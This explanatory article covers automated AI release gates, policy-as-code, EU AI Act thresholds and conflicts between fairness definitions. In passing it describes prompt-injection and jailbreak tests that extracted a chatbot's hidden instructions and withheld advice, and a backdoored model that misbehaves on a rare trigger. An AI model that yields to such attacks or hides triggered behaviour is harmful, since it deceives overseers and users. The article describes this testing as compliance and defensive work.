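# Human judgement in automated AI governance: fairness trade-offs, legal interpretation and the limits of policy checks

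## What happens in an automated AI release pipeline?

A release pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that builds, tests, approves and deploys each new version of an AI system. Organisations that use machine learning usually update their models repeatedly, correcting the code, retraining on newer data or replacing the model on schedules that can be monthly, weekly or even daily. Software companies developed release pipelines to catch programming faults before they reached customers. Organisations now also use them to enforce governance rules, for example by blocking a new version that has no risk assessment on file.

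Some decisions are hard to automate this way. A model can satisfy one reasonable definition of fairness and violate another, and a law can depend on a word with no settled meaning, such as "appropriate". Someone then has to decide, and it matters who decides, when, and with what information. The process is easiest to follow through an example, an imaginary lender that updates its credit model.

### A lender updates its credit model

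The lender's model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender approves applicants whose score clears a cut-off. Version 14 is in use, and the arrival of another quarter's repayment records triggers work on version 15. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production that the company last reviewed in 2024, lists new training data among the usual triggers. The pipeline can also start manually, on a schedule, when the live model's performance falls, or when the distribution of the incoming data changes. A developer's change to the code also sets off a new build and round of tests.

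The pipeline checks the records before training. If a column is missing or holds the wrong type of value, the run stops so that the data team can investigate. If the columns are in order but the values have shifted, for example because applicants' incomes have dropped, the shift is a reason to retrain. Training produces a candidate model, and the pipeline measures its accuracy on records held back from training. It compares the result with version 14's, both overall and for segments such as regions, because accuracy can improve on average while getting worse for one part of the population. Further tests confirm that the candidate runs on the lender's servers and returns scores in the expected format.

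Version 15 now goes into the model registry, a catalogue of trained versions. The pipeline also records which version of the code it used, when each step started and finished, what the tests measured, and where to find the previous model if the lender needs to go back to it.

Before a model version moves from the registry to live use, it reaches a gate, where software passes the release, blocks it or sends it to a person. If version 15 passes, it usually starts with a canary deployment, in which it scores a small share of applications while version 14 handles the rest. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a typical safeguard, which stops the rollout if the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by more than 2%. After full deployment, monitoring software compares incoming applications with the training data. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026)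 describes a design in which retraining starts automatically once a standard measure of the difference between two distributions exceeds 0.20. Retraining produces version 16, which goes to the same gate.

How much of the release is automated depends on what changed. In Google Cloud's guide, an existing pipeline that retrains a model on new data also deploys it automatically. When engineers change the pipeline itself, people deploy the new pipeline to production by hand after several successful runs in a rehearsal environment. The model the lender retrains each quarter could therefore go live without human review unless a gate sends it to someone.

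### Rules that a machine can evaluate

The governance rules at the gate are written as policy-as-code, meaning programs that a machine can evaluate. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025) write in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* that an organisation can version and test these rules like other software. A program called a policy engine evaluates them. In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) found that the most widely used engine in their sample was Open Policy Agent, which is free and general-purpose and has its own rule language.

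Open Policy Agent receives structured data, typically a text file of named fields and values. For version 15, the file might hold the version number, the accuracy, a fairness score, the location of the test report and the name of anyone who has approved the release. Open Policy Agent evaluates these fields against the rules and returns a decision, which can be a plain yes or no or more detailed output, such as a list of every violation with a message for each. It does not run or inspect the credit model. The pipeline requests the decision and acts on it; Open Policy Agent does not stop a release itself. This separation lets a compliance team change a rule without changing the lender's other software.

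Two rules from Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, show what a gate can contain. In the paper they govern models that detect fraud and disputed payments, and they belong to a set of proposed extensions that the authors have not tested. They carry over easily to credit. One concerns the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If version 15 approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. In simplified form the rule reads:

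```
DENY promotion of a model
  IF its lowest impact ratio < 0.80
```

"Promotion" here means the move from the registry into live use. The original rule also denies promotion if the model raises too many alerts, or too many false ones within any segment. The other rule calls for a person:

```
HOLD promotion of a model
  UNTIL someone in the role "ModelRiskValidator" approves it
```

Raghav and colleagues call the numbers illustrative. The 0.80 threshold matches a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, and meeting it does not make a credit model lawful.

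Both rules apply to version 15. When rules of equal priority conflict in this architecture, a denial overrides a request for approval, which overrides a permission. If version 15 has a ratio of 0.75, it is denied and the validator never receives the case. If the ratio is 0.82, the denial does not apply and the release needs approval from the validator, who gets a summary of the model and a check that nobody has altered its files. The validator can therefore refuse a model that passed the fairness check but cannot approve one that failed it.

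A gate can also approve a model because information is missing. In Open Policy Agent, a reference to a field that does not exist yields "undefined", and a rule with an undefined condition produces no result. If the lender forgets to run the fairness test, the file contains no impact ratio, so the condition "below 0.80" is never true and a gate with only that rule would approve the model. One remedy is to add a rule that checks for missing information. Foalem and colleagues give an example from cloud computing, a rule that flags any new server without a label for auditing and cost tracking. Another remedy is to refuse by default. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes "fail-closed" designs, which promote a model only when all the required evidence is present and satisfies the rules.

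### Thresholds and proxies

In this check, 0.80 is the threshold, the value at which the result changes from pass to fail. The impact ratio is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for fair treatment, which nobody can measure directly. Nearly every governance check that produces a number has a proxy and a threshold, and people choose both.

The closest published match to the lender's situation is *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, by Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026). They built a credit-scoring model on 1,000 public German loan records. In their scenario, a compliance officer writes five checks, three on the data before training and two on the finished model.

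| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of good and bad loans in the data | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Impact ratio by gender, in the data | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Impact ratio by age, in the data | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
| Gap between the genders in positive predictions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

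The officer also chooses how the software responds to the failure on age. In "monitor" mode it only logs the result, in "warn" mode it raises an alert and continues, and in "block" mode it halts the run. The developers then reweighted the training records to even out the genders, which reduced the last figure in the table to 0.012. The disparity by age remained because the reweighting had not addressed it.

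Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a passing score of 0.818 for gender, but their breakdown gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. Both percentages are close to 30%, the share of bad loans in this dataset, so the breakdown appears to count bad risks instead of the approvals a lender would want to count. A policy engine would compare either ratio with 0.80 in the same way. A ratio of exactly 0.80 passes the rule in the Unified Policy Architecture but fails the one here.

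### What such checks do well

Automated checks are most dependable for questions about records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for language models that verifies digital signatures, the versions of the data and code behind a model, and whether security scans and basic tests took place. The gate ties each claim to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. For the lender, such a gate could confirm that a fairness report exists, that it describes version 15 and not version 14, and that the signature on the approval is genuine. The gate makes these comparisons on every release and leaves a record, while people make them slowly and make mistakes when tired.

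The pipeline can also handle doubtful cases to a limited extent. Tan and colleagues describe a model from a public website that arrives with no signature, in a file format that could run hidden code when opened. Their gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing so that a person can sort it out. But they acknowledge that inspecting files cannot fully detect problems in behaviour, such as a model trained to misbehave when a rare trigger appears. In a 2025 article about AI-written code, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source infrastructure, similarly argues that policy engines excel at clear yes-or-no rules, while greyer cases need layers of review that include people.

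Raghav and colleagues point out that an engine cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has written as a rule, and that it cannot block an action that bypasses the gate. If an engineer at the lender can copy version 15 straight onto the live servers, the two rules above will not prevent it.

It is hard to tell how common these gates are. Of the 399 open-source projects that Foalem and colleagues examined, about 1% were for machine learning operations; most used policy-as-code for documentation, tools or general infrastructure. But public code is weak evidence of what banks run internally. The lender's pipeline is technically ordinary, but there is little evidence yet on how well such gates work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes in the research literature, but few long-term evaluations in real use.

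### Where people exercise judgement

Even a fully automatic gate contains human judgement, because people wrote its rules. The lender's compliance officer decides which groups to compare, which measure to use, where to set the threshold and whether a failure blocks the release or only produces a warning. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that ethics enters their system "as an input to the thresholds, not as an output of the machinery". Their format has a field for justifying each threshold, which might cite a regulator's guideline or a documented consultation. The field makes the choice visible to an auditor, but it accepts any text. Decisions at this stage also have the widest effect, because they apply to every later version until someone revises the rule.

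At the gate, the validator judges one version of the model. They have version 15's results and can consider things the rule's author did not foresee, such as a recent change in the law or an odd result for a small group. A lender may also want to release a model despite a failed check, in which case it needs to record that decision as an exception. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) offers a format for exceptions to the rules that govern AI agents already in use, with a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. The same three entries would suit a release. Organisations differ in which releases they send to a person, and the research offers limited help with designing this step. Nirujan and colleagues report that many studies accept the need for human review, but fewer provide concrete ways to assign responsibility or fit a person's decision into the workflow.

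People can also review a release afterwards, using monitoring data, complaints and the gate's own records, and return to version 14 if they find a problem. By then version 15 has already scored real applicants. Late review is even harder in lending, because a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The records may also be sparse. One study in the review by Nirujan and colleagues found that developers rarely logged fairness measures in 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation.

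### A release is not a loan decision

Deciding whether to put a model into use differs from deciding on one loan application. A loan officer who overrules version 15 to approve an applicant changes only that person's outcome, but if the validator refuses version 15, it scores nobody. The validator also relies on error rates and impact ratios, which can only be calculated for groups, rather than on one person's income and history.

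Raghav and colleagues assign the two kinds of approval to different roles. In their banking example, an AI agent needs a fraud officer's approval to block a customer's account permanently, while a new detection model needs approval from the model risk validator. The fraud officer may handle many accounts in a day and knows each customer's case. The validator reviews new versions far less often, but each approval covers every customer the model will assess.

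## Which requirements can become pass-or-fail checks?

A requirement can become a pass-or-fail check once someone has decided what counts as passing. Often that decision is trivial, as when the check is whether a test report exists. Sometimes it settles a question that the requirement leaves open. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act involves both kinds of decision. It requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no number, though the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. The instructions for use must also declare how accurate the system is.

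*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no questions separately from those that need an assessment in context. An auditor can check with a yes or no whether a company has documented its error rates, recorded its robustness tests and installed an alert for falling performance. The auditor needs context to judge whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use, or whether the tests cover every relevant scenario. A policy engine can assess whether the testing was thorough only if someone has first defined "thorough" in terms of data the engine can read.

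### Governance-as-Code

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote definitions of this sort for Articles 8 to 15, which contain the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. They wrote 43 checks for generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) as rules for Open Policy Agent. The checks form six modules. In the table below, the top two run before deployment, the middle two at the deployment gate and the bottom two while the system is in use.

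| Module | Subject | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Data and documentation (Articles 10, 11 and 53) | 7 | The supplier of the underlying model has published a summary of its training data |
| Risk registry | Risk management (Article 9) | 8 | A change to the system's source documents triggers a new assessment |
| Robustness testing | Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | 9 | The system withstands the required share of attacks |
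| Output monitoring | Bias and transparency (Articles 10 and 13) | 5 | Answers do not vary with the user's apparent age or gender |
| Oversight hooks | Human oversight (Article 14) | 7 | An irreversible action waits for a person's approval |
| Audit logging | Record-keeping (Article 12) | 7 | Any tampering with the logs leaves evidence |

Many of the checks compare records. Some chatbots look up passages in a collection of documents before they answer, so their answers can change if staff replace the documents, even though the model is the same. One risk registry check therefore computes a digest of the collection and compares it with the digest from the last assessment. Any difference triggers a new assessment, without anyone having to judge whether the new documents are better or worse.

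Similarly, the check on the supplier's summary confirms that the summary exists and that software can read it, but not that it is accurate. Companies often build on a model they bought from someone else, and Paul and Nandy read the Act as requiring these companies to document only the parts they control, such as their own training examples. The companies rely on the supplier for the rest.

Simpler compliance tools often omit these requirements. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 publicly available tools, most of them online questionnaires. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. A questionnaire works well for finding out whether a system screens job applicants, but poorly for finding out whether its logs are complete. None of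 the 12 tools visibly checked that a user's answers made sense. A release pipeline already contains much of the evidence that a questionnaire lacks.

### How "appropriate" becomes a number

For the robustness requirement, Paul and Nandy test a system with a set of attacks. Some hide instructions in the text that the system processes, and others use prompts designed to get around its restrictions. The measured rate is the share of attacks that the system withstands, and it must be at least as high as a required rate:

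```
required rate = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)
```

The claimed baseline is the rate the provider stated in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the company will let performance fall below that rate. The floor is the lowest acceptable rate for the field, which the company takes from a published benchmark or an official standard.

Suppose the floor is 0.85, the claimed baseline 0.93 and the tolerated loss 0.05. The baseline minus the loss is 0.88, which is above the floor, so the required rate is 0.88. A system with a measured rate of 0.87 fails. If the company had declared a tolerated loss of 0.08, the required rate would be 0.85 and the same system would pass.

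Claiming a lower baseline reduces the required rate, just as tolerating a larger loss does. With a baseline of 0.90 and a tolerated loss of 0.05, the required rate is again 0.85. Only the floor prevents a company from reducing the rate further, so the source of the floor matters a great deal. A separate test confirms that the required rate is not below the floor. The formula already guarantees this, so the test would catch only a number that someone had entered without using the formula.

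The best source for a floor would be a harmonised standard, which the EU recognises as a way to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI has appeared. It covers quality management, which Governance-as-Code leaves out. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were delayed. Paul and Nandy wrote for a deadline of August 2026, but the rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

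Until more standards exist, a company has to choose a benchmark and justify it. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, but note that its results vary greatly between types of task. A minimum score that suits summarising may therefore be wrong for financial advice.

The method's main benefit is that it exposes these choices. Paul and Nandy write that the subjectivity is "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated". The pipeline stores the floor, the baseline and the tolerated loss with their sources, so an assessor can see that a company chose 0.08 and dispute that value.

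### Eight proxies for biased framing

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". A credit model gives each applicant a score or a decision, and a check can compare these between groups. A chatbot's bias may lie in how it presents advice, for example if it encourages one customer to invest and warns another with the same question about the dangers. Paul and Nandy call this framing, and they measure it through eight proxies:

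- how positive or negative the advice is
- the balance between words about caution and words about opportunity
- how often the answer hedges
- how many direct instructions it gives
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes per 100 words or word fragments
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how many specific figures it offers

The test sends the chatbot the same request many times, varying one detail about the user, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or apparent gender. Software calculates the eight measures for each answer. A statistical test then checks whether any measure differs between groups by more than chance would readily explain, with a correction because running eight tests makes a false alarm more likely. The chatbot passes only if none of the eight measures differs significantly, at a significance level the company declares in advance.

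Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the proxies simplify framing and will miss biases that they do not measure. A chatbot could recommend a more expensive loan to older customers in the same tone, at the same reading level and with the same number of figures. The procedure also varies one attribute at a time, so it could miss a bias that affects only older women. The published version does not include disability or religion.

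The result also depends on how many requests the company sends. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests from younger users and 16% from older ones. With 50 requests per group, that is 5 refusals against 8. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot passes. With 1,000 requests per group, it is 100 against 160, and the chatbot fails. A company that tests less is more likely to pass, so the number of requests needs as much scrutiny as the significance level.

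The test can detect differences in the advice, but a person has to decide whether they are justified. For example, an adviser might reasonably be more cautious with a customer who has a low income or is close to retirement.

### What the evaluation found

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems that companies were already using. One was a regulated advisory service's chatbot, which answered 12,000 queries a day, and the other generated 3,500 pieces of marketing text a day. Lawyers and engineers also audited both systems by hand. They found eight problems with the chatbot and four with the text generator, and the automated checks also found all twelve. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work. The audit with Governance-as-Code took 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. The checks also added about 45 minutes to each run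 of the chatbot's pipeline.

Most of the saving was in gathering evidence. All eight problems with the chatbot involved something missing, such as a record, a test or a review. A third of its 42,000 training examples had no recorded source. The team had edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times without a compliance review. Nobody had reassessed the system after rebuilding its document collection, although the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Comparing digests was enough to flag the first rebuild.

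Two of the eight findings also relied on declared thresholds for the chatbot's behaviour, but the evidence for these is weaker. In the bias test, three of the eight measures varied with the user's apparent demographics. Paul and Nandy do not report which attributes caused the differences, so readers cannot tell whether any were justified. In the robustness test, 23% of attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice that it was supposed to withhold. Paul and Nandy count both as failures, but they do not give the floor, the baseline or the tolerated loss. A chatbot that withstands 92% of attempts to obtain forbidden advice would pass in the example above. The company had never tested the chatbot against attacks, so it is also unclear what baseline it could have claimed.

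Two systems are a small sample, and the comparison can only reveal problems that the human auditors found, not those that both they and the software missed. Paul and Nandy also do not report false alarms, meaning flagged failures that reviewers then dismissed. A tool that raised thirty alarms to find eight problems would be much less useful than one that raised eight. The 18 hours do not appear to include writing the rules or choosing the thresholds, and there are no labour figures for the text generator.

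The checks can also flag requirements that do not apply to a system, as they did for the text generator. Paul and Nandy classify it as limited-risk, so its main duty under the Act is transparency. Only one of its four findings, the lack of a machine-readable mark on its output, concerns that duty. The other three cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems, as *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains. If the classification is right, those three problems are not breaches of the Act, though the company may still want to fix them.

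Governance-as-Code takes the classification as given, because Paul and Nandy regard it as a legal judgement. They also leave out quality management, registration and the formal procedure for assessing conformity, which they describe as organisational processes. The software covers contracts only partly. It can verify that a supplier has delivered a document the contract requires, but a person has to interpret the contract's finer points. The twelve "failures" rest on Paul and Nandy's own reading of the Act, and they expect others to disagree with it.

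### Rules and standards

Replacing "appropriate" with 0.88 turns what legal scholars call a standard into a rule. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules typically take more effort to write. Standards take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the standard means for them and a court has to do so again later. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

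Article 15 is a standard, and Governance-as-Code converts it into a company's private rule. A good argument for doing this is that a company has to decide whether to release version 15 before any regulator has assessed it, so someone will apply some idea of "appropriate" whether or not they write it down. If they write down a number, the company can judge every release by it. Most of the work is also done once, when the rule is written, so a rule is more attractive to a team that releases weekly than to one that releases every two years.

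But the number binds only the company. A regulator will apply the original standard and may decide that 0.88 was too low, so passing the check shows only that the system met the company's interpretation of the law.

Rules also catch some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should catch. A required rate of 88% blocks a chatbot that withstands 87% of attacks, even if the successful ones only reveal harmless text, but passes one that withstands 90%, even if every successful attack produces dangerous financial advice. More detailed rules, such as a separate threshold for each type of attack, can reduce the mismatch. They are still rules, because someone has to anticipate the cases and choose each number in advance. Kaplow treats this timing as a separate matter from the level of detail.

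People still do much of the conversion by hand. In their review of 44 studies, Nirujan and colleagues describe a "Policy-to-Code Gap", in which principles such as fairness and transparency do not specify what developers should build, what they should measure or what result should trigger action. Many of the systems they reviewed depend on someone to interpret a principle and encode it as a rule or threshold. People may interpret the same principle differently, and the rules can become outdated when the law, the data or the model changes.

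The review shows how hard it is to apply written criteria consistently. Two of its authors used the same criteria to decide which studies to include. When they read the full texts, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of reviewers might have chosen somewhat different studies.

### Four obstacles to automation

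Requirements are hard to automate for four main reasons. There may be no direct way to measure what matters, the requirement may involve conflicting values, people may dispute what it means, or an authorised person may have to make the decision. More than one reason can apply to the same requirement. For example, "appropriate" robustness is hard to measure and has no settled meaning.

Better tools can help most with measurement. Larger sets of attacks cover more of what an attacker might try, and more proxies could detect kinds of framing that the current eight miss. Some things remain hard to measure even with better software. Nirujan and colleagues give the example of a model that warns that a patient is at high risk. If doctors intervene and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct. One system in their review checks medical imaging AI indirectly, by using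 a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and comparing them with the imaging model's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so this system also needs checking.

More accurate measurement does not resolve a conflict between values. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) presents another system that turns obligations into automated checks, and demonstrates it on software that divides computing time between research groups. One check fails if the gap between two groups' hours, as a share of the larger allocation, exceeds a threshold. If one group receives 100 hours and another 70, the gap is 30%, which fails a threshold of 20%. But if the group with 70 hours has half as many researchers, it has more time per person. Equal totals and equal time per person are both defensible aims, so this is a simpler form of the lender's problem with competing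 definitions of fairness. Software can calculate how each option would affect each group's hours, but Sharma and Kunkel describe the choice of measure as "a governance decision" and call their own measure illustrative.

Where people dispute the meaning of a requirement, progress depends more on courts, regulators and standards bodies than on software. Paul and Nandy expect enforcement and new standards to settle some of their thresholds eventually, and a company could then update the numbers without rewriting the checks. Tools can still help by separating legal doubt from missing facts. Tao and colleagues studied 48 reports from eight questionnaire tools and found that, on average, 65% of the sentences contained a word such as "may" or "if". Some of that caution is appropriate, but the reports often failed to show whether the doubt came from the law or from a fact the user could have supplied.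 A better tool would identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer.

In Sharma and Kunkel's system, people write and approve each obligation before the software converts it into a check. Sharma and Kunkel tested one record against rule sets for different jurisdictions. It passed the American and Chinese sets but failed the European one because it lacked an explanation of the decision. The software applied each set as written, but whether a set reflects the law depends on the people who wrote it.

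The need for an authorised person does not depend on how well a machine would decide. The lender's rule in the previous section holds a new model until a model risk validator approves it. Even if software learned to predict the validator's decisions almost perfectly, its predictions would not count as approvals, and the validator would not be answerable for them. Only the body that assigns the authority, such as a legislature or a company's board, can remove that requirement.

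Nirujan and colleagues found little research on this last obstacle, as most attention goes to accountability, auditing and compliance. Sending every case to experts is expensive and tiring, so they recommend "selective human oversight", in which people review only some cases. They list the decisions this requires: when to involve a person, which cases to review first, who should review them and what to do when reviewers disagree. Disagreement is likely, because technical staff may judge a model by its statistics across a whole population, while business staff look at whether individual decisions fall on the right side of a cut-off.

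## Why can a fairness check not choose its own definition of fairness?

The lender's gate blocks a credit model if its impact ratio is below 0.80. The lender could instead have checked, for example, whether the model makes mistakes equally often in each group. When one group defaults more often than another, a useful model usually cannot pass both checks. Software can calculate every fairness measure, but it can rank them only if someone has said which mistakes matter most.

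### Three definitions

Suppose the lender tests version 15 on 1,000 past borrowers from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 200 borrowers defaulted, and in group B, 100 did. The base rate, which is the share of a group that actually had the predicted outcome, is therefore 20% for group A and 10% for group B. A positive prediction is a flag that the borrower will default, and the lender refuses anyone the model flags.

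In both groups, the model flags 60% of the people who defaulted, and 60% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 200 people in group A, of whom 120 defaulted and 80 repaid. In group B it flags 100, of whom 60 defaulted and 40 repaid. Three common definitions of fairness give different verdicts on this model:

- **Demographic parity** requires the model to flag the same share of each group. It flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so it fails.
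- **Equalised odds** requires two rates to match. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of defaulters the model flags, is 60% in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of creditworthy borrowers it flags, is 80 out of 800 in group A (10%) and 40 out of 900 in group B (4.4%). The model fails.
- **Predictive parity** requires a flag to be correct equally often in each group. This share, the positive predictive value (PPV), is 60% in both, so the model passes.

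A creditworthy borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly denied a loan as one in group B. Yet a loan officer who looked only at the flagged applications would find the flags equally reliable for both groups.

As with the German credit data, the impact ratio depends on whether the check counts approvals or refusals. If two groups have approval rates of 80% and 90%, the ratio is 0.89, which passes the 0.80 rule. The same decisions give refusal rates of 20% and 10% and a ratio of 0.50, which fails.

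### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic links these measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of defaulters is N × p, and the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags accompany each correct one. At 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of creditworthy people, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

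```
FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR
```

The first term is the odds of default, which are 0.25 in group A and 0.11 in group B. If the other two terms are the same for both groups, group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times group B's, the same ratio as the odds. The two rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a creditworthy borrower.

The lender can adjust the model, but each adjustment moves the errors onto someone else. The table shows two ways to equalise the false positive rates.

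| Model | Creditworthy borrowers refused (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) | Share of flags that are correct (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 (10%) / 40 (4.4%) | 80 / 40 | 60% / 60% |
| More wrong flags in B | 80 (10%) / 90 (10%) | 80 / 40 | 60% / 40% |
| Fewer flags in A | 36 (4.4%) / 40 (4.4%) | 147 / 40 | 60% / 60% |

Raising group B's false positive rate to 10% satisfies equalised odds, because the true positive rates already match. But the lender then refuses loans to 50 more creditworthy people in group B and loses their business, and nobody in group A gains. Most of the people flagged in group B are now creditworthy. Flagging fewer people in group A instead gives loans to 44 more of its creditworthy borrowers, but also to 67 more people who default. Those defaults cost the lender money and leave the borrowers with debts they cannot repay. This option still fails equalised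 odds, because the model catches only 27% of group A's defaulters, against 60% of group B's.

Better data might let the lender cut the wrong flags in group A to 36 without missing any more defaulters. This would satisfy equalised odds and harm no creditworthy borrower. But a gate that enforced predictive parity would block the improvement, because 77% of the flags in group A would be correct, against 60% in group B.

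The best-known example of this conflict is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At these rates, the identity implies that a tool with equal PPVs and equal true positive rates for both groups would still rate Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk 1.6 times as often as white ones.

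Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions, calibration within groups, means that among the people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A model that meets them approximately must be close to one of these exceptions.

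The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of experts. Sending the lender's model to a human validator therefore does not remove the conflict, though the validator can decide which error is worse. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) found similar conflicts when fairness depends on how much people benefit from a scarce resource, so measuring benefits instead of errors does not avoid them.

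### A gate that would block a perfect model

Hossain, Khan and colleagues built a gate that checks models against two of these definitions, and describe it in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*. Their main model predicts heart disease from 303 patient records collected at the Cleveland Clinic. The gate blocks the model if either of two gaps between men and women exceeds 0.05. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women that the model flags as having heart disease. The equalised-odds gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

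| Model | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.31 | 0.00 | 88% | block |
| After correction | 0.04 | 0.03 | 86% | pass |

According to these figures, the gate blocked a model whose error rates were the same for both sexes because the model flagged more men than women. To correct this difference, Hossain and colleagues gave more weight to training records with rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis. They describe the outcome as a large gain in fairness with little downside.

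But the men in this dataset do have heart disease more often. In the Cleveland file that Aha (1988) documented in *Heart Disease Databases*, 25 of the 97 women (26%) and 114 of the 206 men (55%) have it. In a common 270-patient version of the data, the rates are similar, at 23% of women and 55% of men. A perfect model would flag exactly the patients who have the disease. Its parity gap would be about 0.30, six times the limit, so the gate would block it. A parity check by age would block it too. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports disease in 60% of the patients above the average age and 30% of those below it.

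A recorded base rate can be misleading. These patients had all undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries, so the figures also reflect which men and women doctors chose to examine. Someone who thought the difference between the sexes came mostly from referral habits might want the model to ignore it. The gate has no information about referrals and applies the same limit whatever caused the difference.

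The published results are also hard to reconcile with each other. When a model satisfies equalised odds, its parity gap follows from the base rates:

```
parity gap = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)
```

If the lender raises group B's false positive rate to 10%, the parity gap is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.05, which matches the model flagging 20% of group A and 15% of group B. For a heart model that is 86% accurate, TPR minus FPR is about 0.7, so the parity gap should be around 0.2. An equalised-odds gap of 0.03 could reduce it only slightly. Both reported gaps could hold on the actual patients only if the model's accuracy were no higher than about 65%.

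One possible explanation is that the researchers measured the gaps on reweighted records. Their weights make heart disease equally common in men and women, which removes the conflict, but the reweighted records no longer describe the real patients. The figures before correction are also odd. Hossain and colleagues write that they ran the initial audit before training the model, and a parity gap of about 0.3 with no difference in errors is what they would get by treating the recorded diagnoses as predictions. The gate's rules are clear, but these results are weak evidence that a model can satisfy them without losing much accuracy.

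### What equal rates would cost patients

The gate uses a validation set of a fifth of the records, or about 61 patients. The researchers kept the proportions of sex and disease the same as in the whole dataset, so the set has about 20 women, 5 with heart disease, and 41 men, 23 with heart disease. A perfect model would flag those 5 women and 23 men. To bring the parity gap below 0.05, it would have to miss 11 of the 23 men who are ill or flag 6 healthy women. Either change would make the model fail the equalised-odds check.

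A missed diagnosis is usually worse than an unnecessary test. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Heart)* page, which hosts the 270-patient version, gives a missed case a weight of 5 and a false alarm a weight of 1. With those weights, missing the 11 men totals 55 and flagging the 6 women totals 6. The false alarms do far less harm overall, but they all fall on healthy women. A table of weights also cannot show whether that is fair, because it adds up harm without regard to who suffers it.

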